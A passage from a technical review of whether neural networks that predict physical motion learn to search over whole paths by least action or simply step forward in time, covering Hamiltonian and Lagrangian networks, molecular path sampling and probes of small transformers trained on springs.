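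### Descent on the action for six systems

In *Nature's Cost Function*, Greydanus and two co-authors extended the method to a falling body, a pendulum, a double pendulum, three bodies attracting one another, a gas and the inner planets. In most cases they ran 500 rounds of descent and compared the result with a solution computed step by step. For the double pendulum, the mean squared error fell from 0.170 to 0.003. For the three bodies, which needed 1,000 rounds, it fell from about 0.01 to 0.000006.

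These results depended on a good starting point. In the pendulum experiment, the descent first reached the expected swing, but after more rounds it moved to another valid motion, in which the pendulum swings up, hangs vertically and then falls into the required final position. The paper attributes this to the fact that fixing the two ends does not fix the energy. Its authors tried several remedies:

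- Freezing extra points near both ends made little difference unless they froze large parts of the path.
- Penalising departures from the correct total energy helped to some extent.
- Penalising changes in energy from one moment to the next gave no noticeable benefit and sometimes made things worse.
- Starting from the stepped solution with random noise added, and stopping early, worked best.

The last remedy shows that descent can repair a damaged path, but something must first compute that path by stepping. A network that relied on this method would also need a mechanism for stepping.

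Razdan, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Fermat's Principle to Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, teach the same kind of descent to undergraduates. They also cover physics-informed networks, which can take a time as input and give a position as output. Training adjusts the weights until the resulting curve obeys the equation of motion at a chosen set of times. Here the search over paths happens during training, and the finished network only stores the resulting path.

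### Why descent fails at a saddle point

The pendulum's behaviour is also typical of descent near a saddle point, where the slope is zero but some directions lead downhill. Over long enough times, most stationary paths are saddle points, although *Nature's Cost Function* assumes that they are almost always paths of least action.

The spring from the earlier example shows the problem. If we record its position once a second for 4 seconds, with both ends at x = 0, the slope of the action at each middle point is

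xₖ − xₖ₋₁ − xₖ₊₁

Resting at zero is a valid motion because it makes every slope zero. If descent starts from that path with a half-wave bump added, 1 millimetre high in the middle, and each round subtracts half the slope, the bump grows by 21% per round and is over a metre high after 37 rounds. It never stops growing, because the action has no lowest value.

Local stepping avoids this difficulty. Its rule, xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − xₖ₋₁, keeps a resting spring at rest. Starting from positions of 0 and 1 millimetre, it gives 1, 0, −1, −1 and 0, an oscillation with a period of 6 seconds, close to the true 6.28.

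*A new variational discretization technique for initial value problems bypassing governing equations* (Rothkopf and Nordström, 2022) describes a remedy, which is to minimise the size of the slopes instead of the action. Every stationary path then has the lowest possible score, zero, even if it is a saddle point. With a suitable step size, the spring's bump now halves about every 16 rounds. Newton's method also works, because it solves for zero slopes and does not require the action to fall.

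But each slope measures how far the path departs from the stepping rule at one point. A network that could compute these slopes would already have the equation it needs to step forward, so it would gain little by searching whole paths unless the task made stepping difficult.

### Searching without an endpoint

The usual objection to searching whole paths is that a forecaster does not know where the path ends. Rothkopf and Nordström avoid this problem with the doubled path described earlier, which uses two copies of the motion.

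The test case is a falling mass with a starting height of 1 and an initial upward velocity of 0.3, in units where gravity is also 1. In the first version of the doubled search, the two copies agreed with each other, but only about half of their 32 points lay on the true path. The rest formed a zigzag below it, because the grid version of velocity did not rule out certain rapid oscillations. Building the starting height and velocity into the velocity calculation removed the zigzag.

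So search is still possible when the endpoint is missing, but it is more complicated. For a path with 32 points, the first version of the program had to find 64 heights and four auxiliary variables that enforced the conditions at the ends. A local stepper needs only the current height and velocity.

Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, study a simpler search that also needs only the initial state. The program guesses all the later states at once. It compares each guess with what the stepping rule gives when applied to the guessed state one step earlier, adds up the squared differences and adjusts all the guesses to reduce the total. The total is zero only for the true path.

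This search can be faster than stepping because a parallel computer can work on the whole path at once. Gonzalez and colleagues prove that for predictable systems, in which small errors die away, the search time grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of the path's length. In chaotic systems the search converges too slowly to be useful, because a path can nearly satisfy the stepping rule everywhere and still be far from the correct one.

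Frictionless mechanics is never predictable in this sense because, by Liouville's theorem, its errors cannot shrink in every direction. The method solves linear systems such as the ball and the spring in one round, but it has no advantage over stepping for chaotic systems such as the double pendulum.

### Does a short description favour search?

Hubinger and colleagues give the best general argument that training might produce search. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be simpler than the set of answers it replaces. Their example is a network that must output the route through a long maze. A list of every turn would be long, but a general method for finding routes is short, so strong enough pressure towards short descriptions could produce a maze solver even if training used only one maze.

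They add a simple model of when search pays off. Suppose the environment has N different cases, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total budget of P bits of optimisation and must spend f(x) of it to build a network that can do x bits of optimisation itself. The optimisation applied to each case is then

(P − f(x))/N + x

If a search gains 10 bits per case but takes 50 bits to build, building it for one case loses 40 bits overall. Over 1,000 cases, the net gain is 9.95 bits per case, because the 50 bits are spread across all of them.

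The same stepping rule works for every ball throw, so even millions of throws in the training data don't resemble the 1,000-case situation. Training on many kinds of force would create more variety, and some evidence suggests that variety favours a Lagrangian. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025) examined networks from which a scalar function of the data could be extracted. More than 90% of them learned a Hamiltonian description when trained on only a simple spring or a pendulum, but they switched to a Lagrangian one as more systems were added.

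This supports premise 2 more than premise 3. A short description of many systems might well consist of a Lagrangian for each and one general procedure for computing paths from it, but that procedure could be the Euler–Lagrange equation, which is as general as whole-path search. The equation is probably shorter to describe, because a search needs an initial guess, a way to revise it and a rule for when to stop. No simple local rule gives the shortest route through the maze, so comparing search with a list of turns makes search look better than it would for a ball.

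### What limited computation favours

Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to make learned search less likely, because training can do the computation in advance. They also speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimiser.

Most networks have a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations they can perform in sequence. Predicting the ball's next height takes one application of the stepping rule, while a search has to construct a path beyond the next moment and revise it to get the same height. A network that can store information between outputs, such as a recurrent network, has more time for these revisions, but storing information also makes it easier to apply the stepping rule repeatedly.

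Search may also be harder to learn. Gradient descent improves a network gradually, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that an optimisation algorithm might not become useful until much of it is in place. A stepper is easier to learn because even a rough estimate of the ball's acceleration improves its forecasts, and each correction improves them further.

It is less clear how a network would make long forecasts. A network with only 50 layers could not apply the stepping rule 1,000 times in a single pass to predict the state 1,000 steps ahead. A parallel search might fit if it needed few rounds, and so might a formula like the one for free fall. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) argues that neither shortcut will work in general. Colliding billiard balls can imitate any computer, so a general method for predicting many-body motion must be able to carry out long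 chains of dependent steps. If, as is widely assumed, some problems cannot be solved efficiently in parallel, then fixed-depth networks cannot solve every many-body prediction problem.

Their proof also covers diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise over many passes. If the underlying network has fixed depth, the same limit holds even with unlimited passes. The limit concerns exact answers in the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good approximations, or exact answers for easy systems like the ball. It also doesn't apply to a network that repeatedly receives its own output as input, as a next-state predictor does when forecasting further ahead. The loop carries out the steps in sequence, so the network needs to compute only one at a time.

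### Tasks that fix both ends

A network is more likely to learn to search whole paths if the training task supplies an endpoint. A researcher could hide the middle of a recorded trajectory and train a network to fill it in. The network would then have the same inputs as the action principle, the start and end of the path, but would lack the initial velocity needed to compute the path by local steps.

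Even so, the network might not need to search. For any 2-second flight of the ball, the three missing heights are

y₁ = ¾y₀ + ¼y₄ + 3.75

y₂ = ½y₀ + ½y₄ + 5

y₃ = ¼y₀ + ¾y₄ + 3.75

A network could learn these sums and give the exact stationary path without considering any others. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes the general technique. When there are many similar optimisation problems to solve, a network can learn to predict the solutions directly, which can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem. So a network trained to output optimal paths does not necessarily optimise when it runs.

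A pendulum making large swings would be a harder test, because several motions may connect the same endpoints and no equally simple formula gives the missing positions. If the pendulum's length and the duration of the gap also varied widely, repeatedly revising a candidate path could be an efficient general solution. Premise 3 looks most plausible for this task, which requires filling in missing positions rather than predicting the next state.

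### Finding rare molecular paths

Chemists often know the starting and ending states of a process and need to find the path between them. A protein may stay in one stable shape for a long time before random thermal motion carries it into another, so an ordinary simulation could run for very long without showing the change. Transition path sampling looks for likely routes between the two shapes.

For a molecule subject to friction and random jostling, the probability of a path is proportional to e⁻ˢ, where S is the Onsager–Machlup action. The most probable path minimises S, which is a different quantity from the mechanical action. One term in S penalises large jumps between neighbouring points, another penalises strong forces along the path, and a third favours stable regions of the energy landscape.

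Raja, Šípka and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Minimization Meets Generative Modeling*, minimise this action using a generative model trained on separate snapshots of molecules. The model gives a score, the direction in which a snapshot would become more probable. For molecules in thermal equilibrium, the score is proportional to the physical force. Their program constructs a rough path between the two shapes. It then repeatedly uses the score to calculate the action and moves the path's points to reduce it, keeping the ends fixed, until the action settles.

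For alanine dipeptide, a molecule with 22 atoms, the method took 50 minutes and 10,000 evaluations of the network to compute one path of 1,000 steps. Metadynamics, an established method, took 10 hours and a million force calculations. The new method still found plausible paths for proteins after Raja and colleagues removed 99% of the intermediate shapes from the training data. However, it does not guarantee a representative sample of all possible paths.

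An outside program searches over whole paths here. The network's weights stay frozen, and the network supplies something like a force at each point. People wrote the formula for the action and the procedure for lowering it, so the system's search is not evidence that training produced a search inside the network.

Other models generate the path themselves. *Generative Modeling of Molecular Dynamics Trajectories* (2024) trained a network to produce 1-nanosecond trajectories from their first and last frames, and tested it on 100 peptides outside its training data. *Align Your Structures* (2026) did the same for drug-like molecules over 0.52 nanoseconds. On average, the generated paths were more probable than those from simulations of equal length, but long simulations produced a higher proportion of valid paths.

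A diffusion model that generates a whole trajectory comes closer to what premise 3 describes. Each pass revises every point, and the network has learned which revisions make the trajectory more probable. If a trajectory's probability is proportional to e⁻ˢ, where S is the action, the ideal revision at low noise is in the direction that lowers the action most steeply. The network could therefore learn the slope of the action without being given its formula. But people still write the loop that applies the network repeatedly, and because of the random noise, the model samples likely paths instead of finding the single best one. A search inside the network would have to happen within one pass, and we can't tell whether it does from good trajectories alone.

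Local stepping remains competitive even when both ends of the path are known. In *Stochastic Control Policies for Robust Molecular Transition Path Sampling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a network that takes the molecule's current shape and the target shape and outputs a small extra force. A conventional simulator adds this to the physical forces, advances the molecule one step and runs the network again. They report that such methods tend to give more physically plausible paths than models that construct the whole path at once. The main weakness is that results can vary greatly with the network's random starting weights. Adding randomness to the force reduced this variation and raised the success rate for alanine dipeptide by more than half.

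Like the controller that brought the ball down on time, this network uses the desired end state at every step but does not need to compare whole paths to reach it.

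## Networks built around a Hamiltonian or Lagrangian

Since 2019, researchers have built networks that must compute something that acts as a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian before they can make a forecast. These networks satisfy premise 2 by design, so they show how a network must use such a quantity to predict motion, and whether this involves any search.

### One number and its slopes

An ordinary predictor might take a pendulum's position q and momentum p and output two rates of change, dq/dt and dp/dt. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, replaced these outputs with a single number, H. Their network makes a forecast in three steps:

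1. The network computes H from the current q and p.
2. A program differentiates H with respect to each input and applies Hamilton's equations, dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.
3. A standard numerical integrator uses these rates to advance the state by a short time, and the cycle repeats.

For the thrown ball, a perfectly trained network would compute H = ½p² + 10y. At launch, p is 10, so the slope of H is 10 with respect to both momentum and height. The ball is therefore rising at 10 m/s, and its momentum is falling by 10 units per second. After a tenth of a second, the simplest integrator gives a height of 1 metre and a momentum of 9. A better one gives the correct height, 0.95 metres.

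Training compares the slopes of H with measured rates of change, so nobody has to tell the network the system's energy. Whatever function the network learns, its value stays constant during a forecast, apart from the integrator's errors, because

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

Greydanus and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary network of the same size. Both trained on 25 noisy trajectories of a frictionless spring, with 30 observations each, and predicted individual rates of change about equally well. Over long forecasts, the energy of the spring predicted by the ordinary network gradually drifted from the true value, while the energy predicted by the Hamiltonian network stayed nearly constant. The quantity that the Hamiltonian network conserved differed from the true energy by a constant, which doesn't affect the slopes.

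The design is also a limitation when the system loses energy. When trained on data from a real pendulum with slight friction, the network still kept the energy roughly constant.

### Solving for the acceleration

Hamilton's equations require the momentum p = ∂L/∂v, which for a ball is mass times velocity. For a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, the momentum that goes with the upper angle depends on both angles and both velocities. Calculating it from recorded angles and velocities requires knowing the Lagrangian. *Forecasting Hamiltonian dynamics without canonical coordinates* (2020) deals with this by placing an ordinary network in front of a Hamiltonian one.

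Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, instead had the network output a Lagrangian, which works directly with positions and velocities. Expanding the time derivative in the Euler–Lagrange equation gives

(∂²L/∂v²)·a + (∂²L/∂q∂v)·v = ∂L/∂q

where a is the acceleration. Solving for it gives

a = (∂²L/∂v²)⁻¹ · [∂L/∂q − (∂²L/∂q∂v)·v]

If the system has n coordinates, ∂²L/∂v² is an n × n matrix, and the program has to invert it, which takes computation that grows as n³. For the ball's usual Lagrangian, ½v² − 10y, the matrix is the single number 1, the mixed derivative is zero, and the acceleration is −10.

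The inversion can fail. With the Lagrangian ¼v⁴ − 10y, the second derivative with respect to v is 3v², so the formula divides by zero when the ball stops at its peak. Cranmer and colleagues used a substitute for the inverse that exists even then. They also avoided ReLU, a common network component made of straight-line pieces, because its second derivative is zero.

"Lagrangian Neural Networks" (Cranmer et al., 2020) compares a Lagrangian network with an ordinary one, both trained on the accelerations of a double pendulum from 600,000 random starting states. Their final training errors were almost the same. Over forecasts of 100 steps, the ordinary network's energy was off by 8% of the maximum potential energy on average, compared with 0.4% for the Lagrangian network. In another test, a Lagrangian network learned the motion of a particle moving at close to the speed of light from its position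 and velocity. A Hamiltonian network failed with the same inputs but succeeded when given the correct momentum.

Lagrangian and Hamiltonian networks forecast using the derivatives of a learned function at the system's current state. People worked out the calculus connecting those derivatives to a stationary path before training began. Neither forecasting procedure calculates the action of a path, although one could do so by integrating a Lagrangian network's output along the path, or by integrating p·dq/dt − H with a Hamiltonian network's output as H.

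A Lagrangian network therefore stores a Lagrangian and uses it to compute each step from the current state. Of the three tests for goal-directed computation, it passes the one that involves changing the objective but fails the one that requires comparing options.

### Where the accuracy comes from

If these networks forecast better because they contain a Hamiltonian, then training for accuracy would favour such a description, which would support premise 2. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested whether the Hamiltonian explains the better forecasts in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. They separated the assumptions built into the design and checked how much each contributed to forecasts 20 times as long as the training trajectories.

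Better energy conservation did not explain the advantage. Among networks with the same forecast error, Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than networks that output rates of change directly. A Hamiltonian network conserves the H it has learned, and training fits only the slopes of H. A slope error of 0.1 joules per metre adds up to 1 joule over 10 metres, so H can be far from the true energy even if its slopes are nearly right. The finding is compatible with the double-pendulum result, because the networks in that comparison had equal errors on individual accelerations, not on long forecasts.

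Hamiltonian motion also preserves areas in the plane of position and momentum, as Liouville's theorem requires. Gruver and colleagues trained ordinary networks with a penalty for departing from Hamiltonian structure, including this preservation of area. The penalty made almost no difference to the accuracy of long forecasts, and in some cases the networks closer to Hamiltonian structure made worse forecasts.

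Most of the advantage of Hamiltonian networks came from a simpler assumption, that position changes at the rate given by the velocity. A network with this assumption built in has to learn only the acceleration. Adding the assumption to ordinary networks made them as accurate as Hamiltonian ones on many systems, and it works equally well for systems with friction.

Hamiltonian networks kept an advantage on systems described by angles, such as chains of pendulums. The double pendulum shows why. With unit masses and lengths, angles θ₁ and θ₂ measured from the vertical, and angular velocities ω₁ and ω₂, its Lagrangian is

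L = ω₁² + ½ω₂² + ω₁ω₂cos(θ₁ − θ₂) + 20cos θ₁ + 10cos θ₂

Writing Δ for θ₁ − θ₂, the acceleration of the upper angle is

[10 sin θ₂ cos Δ − 20 sin θ₁ − (ω₂² + ω₁² cos Δ) sin Δ] / (2 − cos² Δ)

and the lower angle needs another formula of the same kind. A single scalar function is much simpler to learn here than the accelerations. For pendulums made of springs and described by ordinary x and y coordinates, the scalar and the accelerations are about equally complicated. On these, the Hamiltonian network's advantage disappeared, and the ordinary network with the velocity assumption sometimes did better.

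So premise 2 holds better for some descriptions of a system than for others. A scalar is the more compact option when a pendulum's motion is recorded as joint angles, but it has less of an advantage when the same motion is recorded as x and y coordinates.

The advantage also did not extend to more complicated machines. Gruver and colleagues tested the networks on simulated robots, which have motors and touch the ground. The Hamiltonian networks forecast worse than plain ones on every robot, because assuming Hamiltonian motion made it hard to fit even the training data.

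### Systems with friction

More recent networks can handle friction and make it easier to see which Lagrangian they have learned. Rayamajhi and Singal (2026), in *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System*, used a simulated spring with weak friction (c = 0.02). One Lagrangian for this spring, eᶜᵗ(½v² − ½x²), depends on time, so they gave the network the time as well as the position and velocity.

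The network predicted the accelerations well, but its scalar did not match the textbook Lagrangian. By trial and error, Rayamajhi and Singal found that the scalar was roughly a multiple of that Lagrangian plus a total time derivative and a constant. These differences don't affect the motion. With noise-free data, the multiple was 0.15 for the network trained without friction and −0.25 for the one trained with it. Because the second multiple is negative, the real path over a short interval maximises the action defined by that network's scalar, whereas it minimises the textbook action. If the learned scalars were objectives, the two networks would have opposite objectives, even though the correct path makes both actions stationary.

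They also trained a Hamiltonian network on the damped spring without time as an input. It learned approximately ½v² + ½x², the spring's energy, which is not a Hamiltonian for the damped motion. The network could still fit the measured rates of change closely because friction this weak changes the acceleration by only about 2% of its largest value. But a forecast made with this function would keep the energy constant, so the spring would never come to rest.

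In *Learning mechanical systems from real-world data using discrete forced Lagrangian dynamics*, Hansen, Celledoni and Tapley (2025) used one network for the Lagrangian and another for forces such as friction. They trained both on sets of three consecutive positions, adjusting the weights so that each set satisfied a version of the Euler–Lagrange equation that includes these forces. To forecast, their program takes two positions, solves the equation for the third, and repeats.

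They trained this model on a double pendulum with friction and then set the learned force to zero. The forecasts closely followed a frictionless double pendulum, which was not in the training data. This is good evidence that the learned Lagrangian had captured the energy-conserving part of the motion. However, the result depended partly on restricting the form of the force. If the force network can represent any force, the data determine only the combined effect of the force and Lagrangian networks, so part of the potential energy's effect could end up in the learned friction force.

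The results also suggest that variational structure can improve accuracy when data are sparse or noisy. With closely spaced measurements of the damped double pendulum, the Lagrangian model was about as accurate as an ordinary network that learned accelerations. When measurements were 2 seconds apart, or had noise equal to 10% of the typical variation in position, the ordinary network's forecasts failed completely, while the Lagrangian model's stayed much closer to the true motion.

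### Least action on real video

Xiao and Ghaffari (2026), in *LaWM*, applied a similar method to real video of twelve types of motion. The name stands for "least action world model", and the paper describes the principle of least action as the rule by which the model moves from one state to the next. This could suggest a search over paths, but a forecast works as follows:

1. A vision system tracks an object through six frames and describes it in each by five numbers, which give its position, orientation, size and shape.
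2. A network summarises these frames as a code of 32 numbers, which determines the learned mass, potential energy and friction for that clip.
3. A program solves a discrete Euler–Lagrange equation, with friction included, for the object's state in the next frame.
4. The program repeats the third step for each later frame.

The equation does not give the next state directly, so the program starts with a guess and corrects it four times. Suppose the frames are half a second apart and the ball's first two heights are 0 and 3.75 metres. The first guess, which assumes constant velocity, is 7.5 metres. This is 2.5 metres too high, and the first correction gives the right answer, 5 metres. The other three corrections change nothing for the ball, but they can matter when the mass or the force depends on position.

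This is a small search, since the program revises a candidate according to how badly it violates the Euler–Lagrange equation. But the candidate is a single next state, and the program never revises earlier states. Xiao and Ghaffari also wrote the search themselves, so training determined the functions in the equation but not the method for solving it.

The complete system had 40% less error than the strongest alternative and reduced the share of forecasts that diverged from 16.2% to 5.7%. Most of this gain came from more accurate tracking. Networks without built-in physics were about as accurate when Xiao and Ghaffari gave them the same tracked coordinates. Gruver and colleagues likewise found that variational structure often contributes less to accuracy than other parts of the design.

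Building physics into the model made it easier to interpret. Its learned potential energy correlated with the slopes of ramps and the lengths of pendulums, although it was not trained to match them. Models with built-in physics also had lower average errors than models without it on types of motion missing from the training data, when both used the same coordinates.

### Forecasting from conserved quantities

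Another design can forecast many moments at once without stepping between them. *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (Saltzis and Tefas, 2026) trains an encoder to convert a system's position, momentum and time into numbers that should stay the same throughout its motion. A decoder converts these numbers back into the position and momentum at any requested time.

For the ball, the constant numbers could be its height y₀ and velocity v₀ at launch. An encoder could calculate them from the height y and velocity v at time t:

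v₀ = v + 10t

y₀ = y − vt − 5t²

At the peak, t = 1, y = 5 and v = 0, so v₀ = 10 and y₀ = 0. The decoder calculates the height at 1.5 seconds as 0 + 10 × 1.5 − 5 × 1.5², which is 3.75 metres. It doesn't use the heights in between or any alternative flights.

In classical mechanics, one way to find such a conversion is to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation for a function closely related to the action. The network learns the conversion directly, so it does not need to represent that function. By design, the decoder exactly reverses the encoder, and both preserve areas as Hamiltonian motion does. For long forecasts, the program divides the time into segments and re-encodes the state at the start of each.

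Saltzis and Tefas prove that this architecture's prediction error on the training data is zero exactly when the encoded numbers stay constant within each segment. Training only comes close to zero error, so they measured how constant the numbers were. They used each encoded state to calculate where its segment had started, then compared the variation in the calculated starting points with how far the system had moved. The ranges in the table cover the medians from three training runs. Hénon–Heiles is a two-coordinate system whose motion can be chaotic.

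| System | Variation on training data | Variation at higher energies |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2–3% | 4–5% |
| Pendulum | 4–7% | 20–22% |
| Hénon–Heiles | 7–12% | 29–31% |

They also fitted probes to read the energy from the encoded numbers. A cubic polynomial recovered the pendulum's energy with an R² of at least 0.949, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. So with a suitable architecture, training for prediction alone can lead a network to encode conserved quantities. This supports only a weaker version of premise 2, because a conserved quantity is constant along the real path but does not identify which paths have stationary action.

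The encoding is not unique, either. An encoder could store the ball's launch height and velocity, or certain combinations of them, and a matching decoder would give the same forecasts. Saltzis and Tefas note that the prediction error is the same for all of these encodings, so which one the network learns depends on the starting weights and the details of training.

### A network that can choose its equation of motion

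The designers of most of these networks decided in advance whether the learned function would act as a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark let training determine this. Their model gives each physical system its own small network, which takes the position x and velocity v and outputs a scalar S. A final layer, shared by all the systems, computes derivatives of S and combines them to predict the acceleration.

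The shared layer starts from four quantities: x, v, and the slopes of S with respect to each, written Sₓ and Sᵥ. It can use each one alone, or multiply it by one or two of six matrices, which are the second derivatives Sₓₓ, Sᵥᵥ and Sₓᵥ and their inverses. The number of possible terms is

4 + (4 × 6) + (4 × 6 × 6) = 172

Training finds a weight for each term, and the weighted sum is the predicted acceleration. The weights are the same for every system, so they work like a general law of motion, while each S describes one particular system. Both standard laws are available. Hamilton's equations need only one term,

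a = −Sₓ

and the Euler–Lagrange equation needs two:

a = Sᵥᵥ⁻¹Sₓ − Sᵥᵥ⁻¹Sₓᵥv

The model first trained on a spring. The experimenters then added five more systems, one every 10,000 training steps: a pendulum, an object pulled by gravity towards a fixed centre, a spring obeying special relativity, and two invented variations on the relativistic spring. They repeated this with 1,000 random seeds, each with different starting weights. Training included a penalty that favoured fewer terms in the model.

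Predicting only a spring put little pressure on the model to find a simple law. The correct acceleration is −x, and x is one of the 172 terms, so a single weight of −1 would have been enough, but one run ended with 42 weights of significant size. Many of the terms were interchangeable, because a spring's S can have constant second derivatives, and x times a constant is just another multiple of x.

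Adding systems reduced the number of terms the model used. In one run, the number that mattered for the spring fell from 20 to 6 by the time the model had learned four systems. By the end, the model was using nearly the same terms for all four. This is direct evidence that predicting many systems favours a more compact description, as premise 2 assumes. However, the share of runs that had stayed accurate throughout fell with each new system.

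### Hamiltonian or Lagrangian

To classify what a run had learned, Fu, Liu and Tegmark fitted its scalar to a combination of the kinetic energy T and the potential energy V:

S ≈ c₁T + c₂V

They counted the scalar as a Hamiltonian (usually T + V) if c₁ and c₂ had the same sign, and as a Lagrangian (usually T − V) if the signs were opposite. The result mentioned earlier, that over 90% of runs started out Hamiltonian-like and later runs became more Lagrangian-like, comes from this count. The shift began with the third system.

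The sign is a weak test of which law the model uses. The spring's energy, S = ½v² + ½x², counts as a Hamiltonian, and it gives the correct acceleration, −x, if the shared layer gives the term Sᵥᵥ⁻¹Sₓ a weight of −1. The spring's Lagrangian, ½v² − ½x², gives the same acceleration with a weight of +1. A model with a "Hamiltonian" scalar could therefore still use the main term of the Euler–Lagrange equation, with the sign of its weight reversed. The test also assigns nearly every scalar to one of the two categories, however poor the fit, and the paper reports that many of the learned functions lay close to the border between them.

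In a second test, the experimenters examined the calculation as well as the scalar. For runs that predicted accurately, they measured how well the model's active terms could be reduced to the two terms of the Euler–Lagrange equation or the single term of Hamilton's. The table gives the average R² scores.

| System | Lagrangian fit | Hamiltonian fit |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic spring | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
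| First invented system | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Second invented system | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Double pendulum | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The scores for the double pendulum are the most informative, because it is a real mechanical system and the gap is large. The comparison somewhat favours the Lagrangian, because a fit to two terms can divide each of the model's 172 contributions between them, and a fit to one term cannot. But this freedom does not guarantee a good score, since fits to two randomly chosen terms usually failed.

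A model can also fit well without literally containing the Euler–Lagrange equation. In the run that learned four systems, most of the surviving terms were products of x and second derivatives, such as Sᵥᵥ⁻¹x, rather than the two terms in the equation. When harder systems came first in training, the model relied more on terms involving Sₓ and v. The details of the learned law therefore depended on the order of training, even where its predictions did not.

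### How much the design decided

The choice of coordinates explains much of the preference for a Lagrangian. The model receives positions and velocities, but Hamilton's equations need momenta. In the double pendulum, the momentum for the upper angle is 2ω₁ + ω₂cos(θ₁ − θ₂), so the rule a = −Sₓ cannot give the right accelerations when S is the total energy written in terms of velocities. The paper notes that velocity coordinates prevent a Hamiltonian from achieving low error and that the shift is therefore "not extremely surprising". It proposes letting a future model learn its own coordinates, which would show whether the preference remains.

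Coordinates don't fully explain the shift. It began with the object under gravity, whose momentum equals its velocity if its mass is 1, so both laws predict its motion perfectly and accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either sign. The cause might be the starting weights, the penalty on extra terms, or the influence of the earlier systems, and the experiment does not distinguish between these.

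The architecture requires the model to compute a scalar, S, and pass information through it, although the model can rely less on S by giving more weight to terms such as x and v. The experiment therefore supports a conditional form of premise 2: if a network already computes a scalar for each system and must predict many systems with one law, it tends to learn scalars that work as Lagrangians. The experiment doesn't show whether a network would develop such a scalar without being built to, and the results of Gruver and colleagues suggest that the pressure to do so is often weak.

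None of this is evidence for or against premise 3, because the model could not search over paths. All 172 terms depend on the position and velocity at a single moment, and none adds up S over time or compares trajectories. To forecast the double pendulum, Fu, Liu and Tegmark used a standard integrator that took accelerations from the model and updated the angles in steps of 0.05 seconds. The energy error was only 0.4% per 100 steps, about as good as that of a network with the Euler–Lagrange equation built in. A test of premise 3 would need a network that could learn either to step forward in time or to search whole paths.

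## What general-purpose networks compute when they predict motion

An ordinary transformer has no equation of motion built into it. It passes a sequence, such as a planet's recorded positions, through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every item in the sequence, using the hidden states of earlier items. The last layer produces the prediction. In principle, training could lead these layers to compute the motion step by step through time, fit a formula to the whole record, or revise candidate paths. Experiments on springs and planetary orbits give some evidence about which of these they do.

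### Four checks on a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers on frictionless springs. The networks had one to five layers and hidden states of 2 to 32 numbers. Each example listed a spring's position and velocity at equally spaced moments, and the network had to predict the next pair. The spring's frequency and the time between moments varied across examples and were not in the input, so the network had to infer them from the positions and velocities.

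The researchers considered three methods that the networks might have learned:

- A linear multistep method extrapolates from the rates of change at several recent moments.
- A Taylor expansion uses the velocity, the acceleration and higher derivatives at the latest moment.
- The matrix exponential multiplies the latest position and velocity by four numbers that give the exact next state.

For a spring with unit frequency and a time step Δt, the matrix exponential amounts to

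new position = x·cos Δt + v·sin Δt

new velocity = v·cos Δt − x·sin Δt

The table shows each method applied to a spring released from rest at x = 1. The multistep row uses a common two-step version, and the Taylor row stops at the third power of Δt.

| Method | Position, velocity after 1 s | Position, velocity after 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix exponential (exact) | 0.54, −0.84 | −0.99, −0.14 |
| Taylor expansion | 0.50, −0.83 | −3.50, 1.50 |
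| Linear multistep | 0.58, −1.23 | 0.79, −5.98 |

The time steps in the training data could be as long as a full swing, so a network that relied on either approximation would have made large errors on many examples.

Each method needs some quantity that is not in the input, such as the sines and cosines in the matrix exponential. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a probe could recover each quantity from the hidden states, whether networks that encoded it better also predicted better, how much of the variation in a hidden state it explained, and whether interventions on it worked. In one intervention, they replaced a hidden state with one reconstructed from the quantity alone and tested whether the network could still forecast. In another, they changed the time step used in the reconstruction and tested whether the forecast changed to match.

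A network can give correct answers without encoding the expected quantity. Suppose the task is to multiply 4 by an unknown number w, given that 2 times w is 6. One network might calculate that w is 3 and multiply 4 by it. Another might calculate that 4 is twice 2 and double the 6, which gives 12 without representing w. On this task, the intervention fully succeeded in only 4 of 25 networks.

On the frictionless spring, the matrix exponential did best on every check. The scores for encoding and explained variation are the highest that any network reached.

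| Check | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Variation explained in a hidden state | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Interventions better than guessing | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

The other two methods may have scored as well as they did only because their quantities are mathematically related to the matrix exponential. To check this, Kantamneni and colleagues built artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone. In these states, the other quantities scored about as well on encoding and explained variation as they had in the real networks. A Lagrangian could also score well without the network using it, since any network that encodes a spring's position x, velocity v and frequency ω encodes every variable in ½v² − ½ω²x².

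All three candidate methods compute the next state from recent ones, so the study did not directly test whether the networks search over whole paths. The results still make such a search unlikely for the frictionless spring. One stepping matrix explains 78% of the variation in a hidden state and interventions on it usually work, which leaves little for a search to explain, although the researchers do not rule out that the network also uses other methods. Researchers could apply the same checks to whole-path search by looking inside the network for positions later than the next one and testing whether successive layers revise them. A network that uses the matrix exponential does not need to compute these positions.

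### Springs with friction

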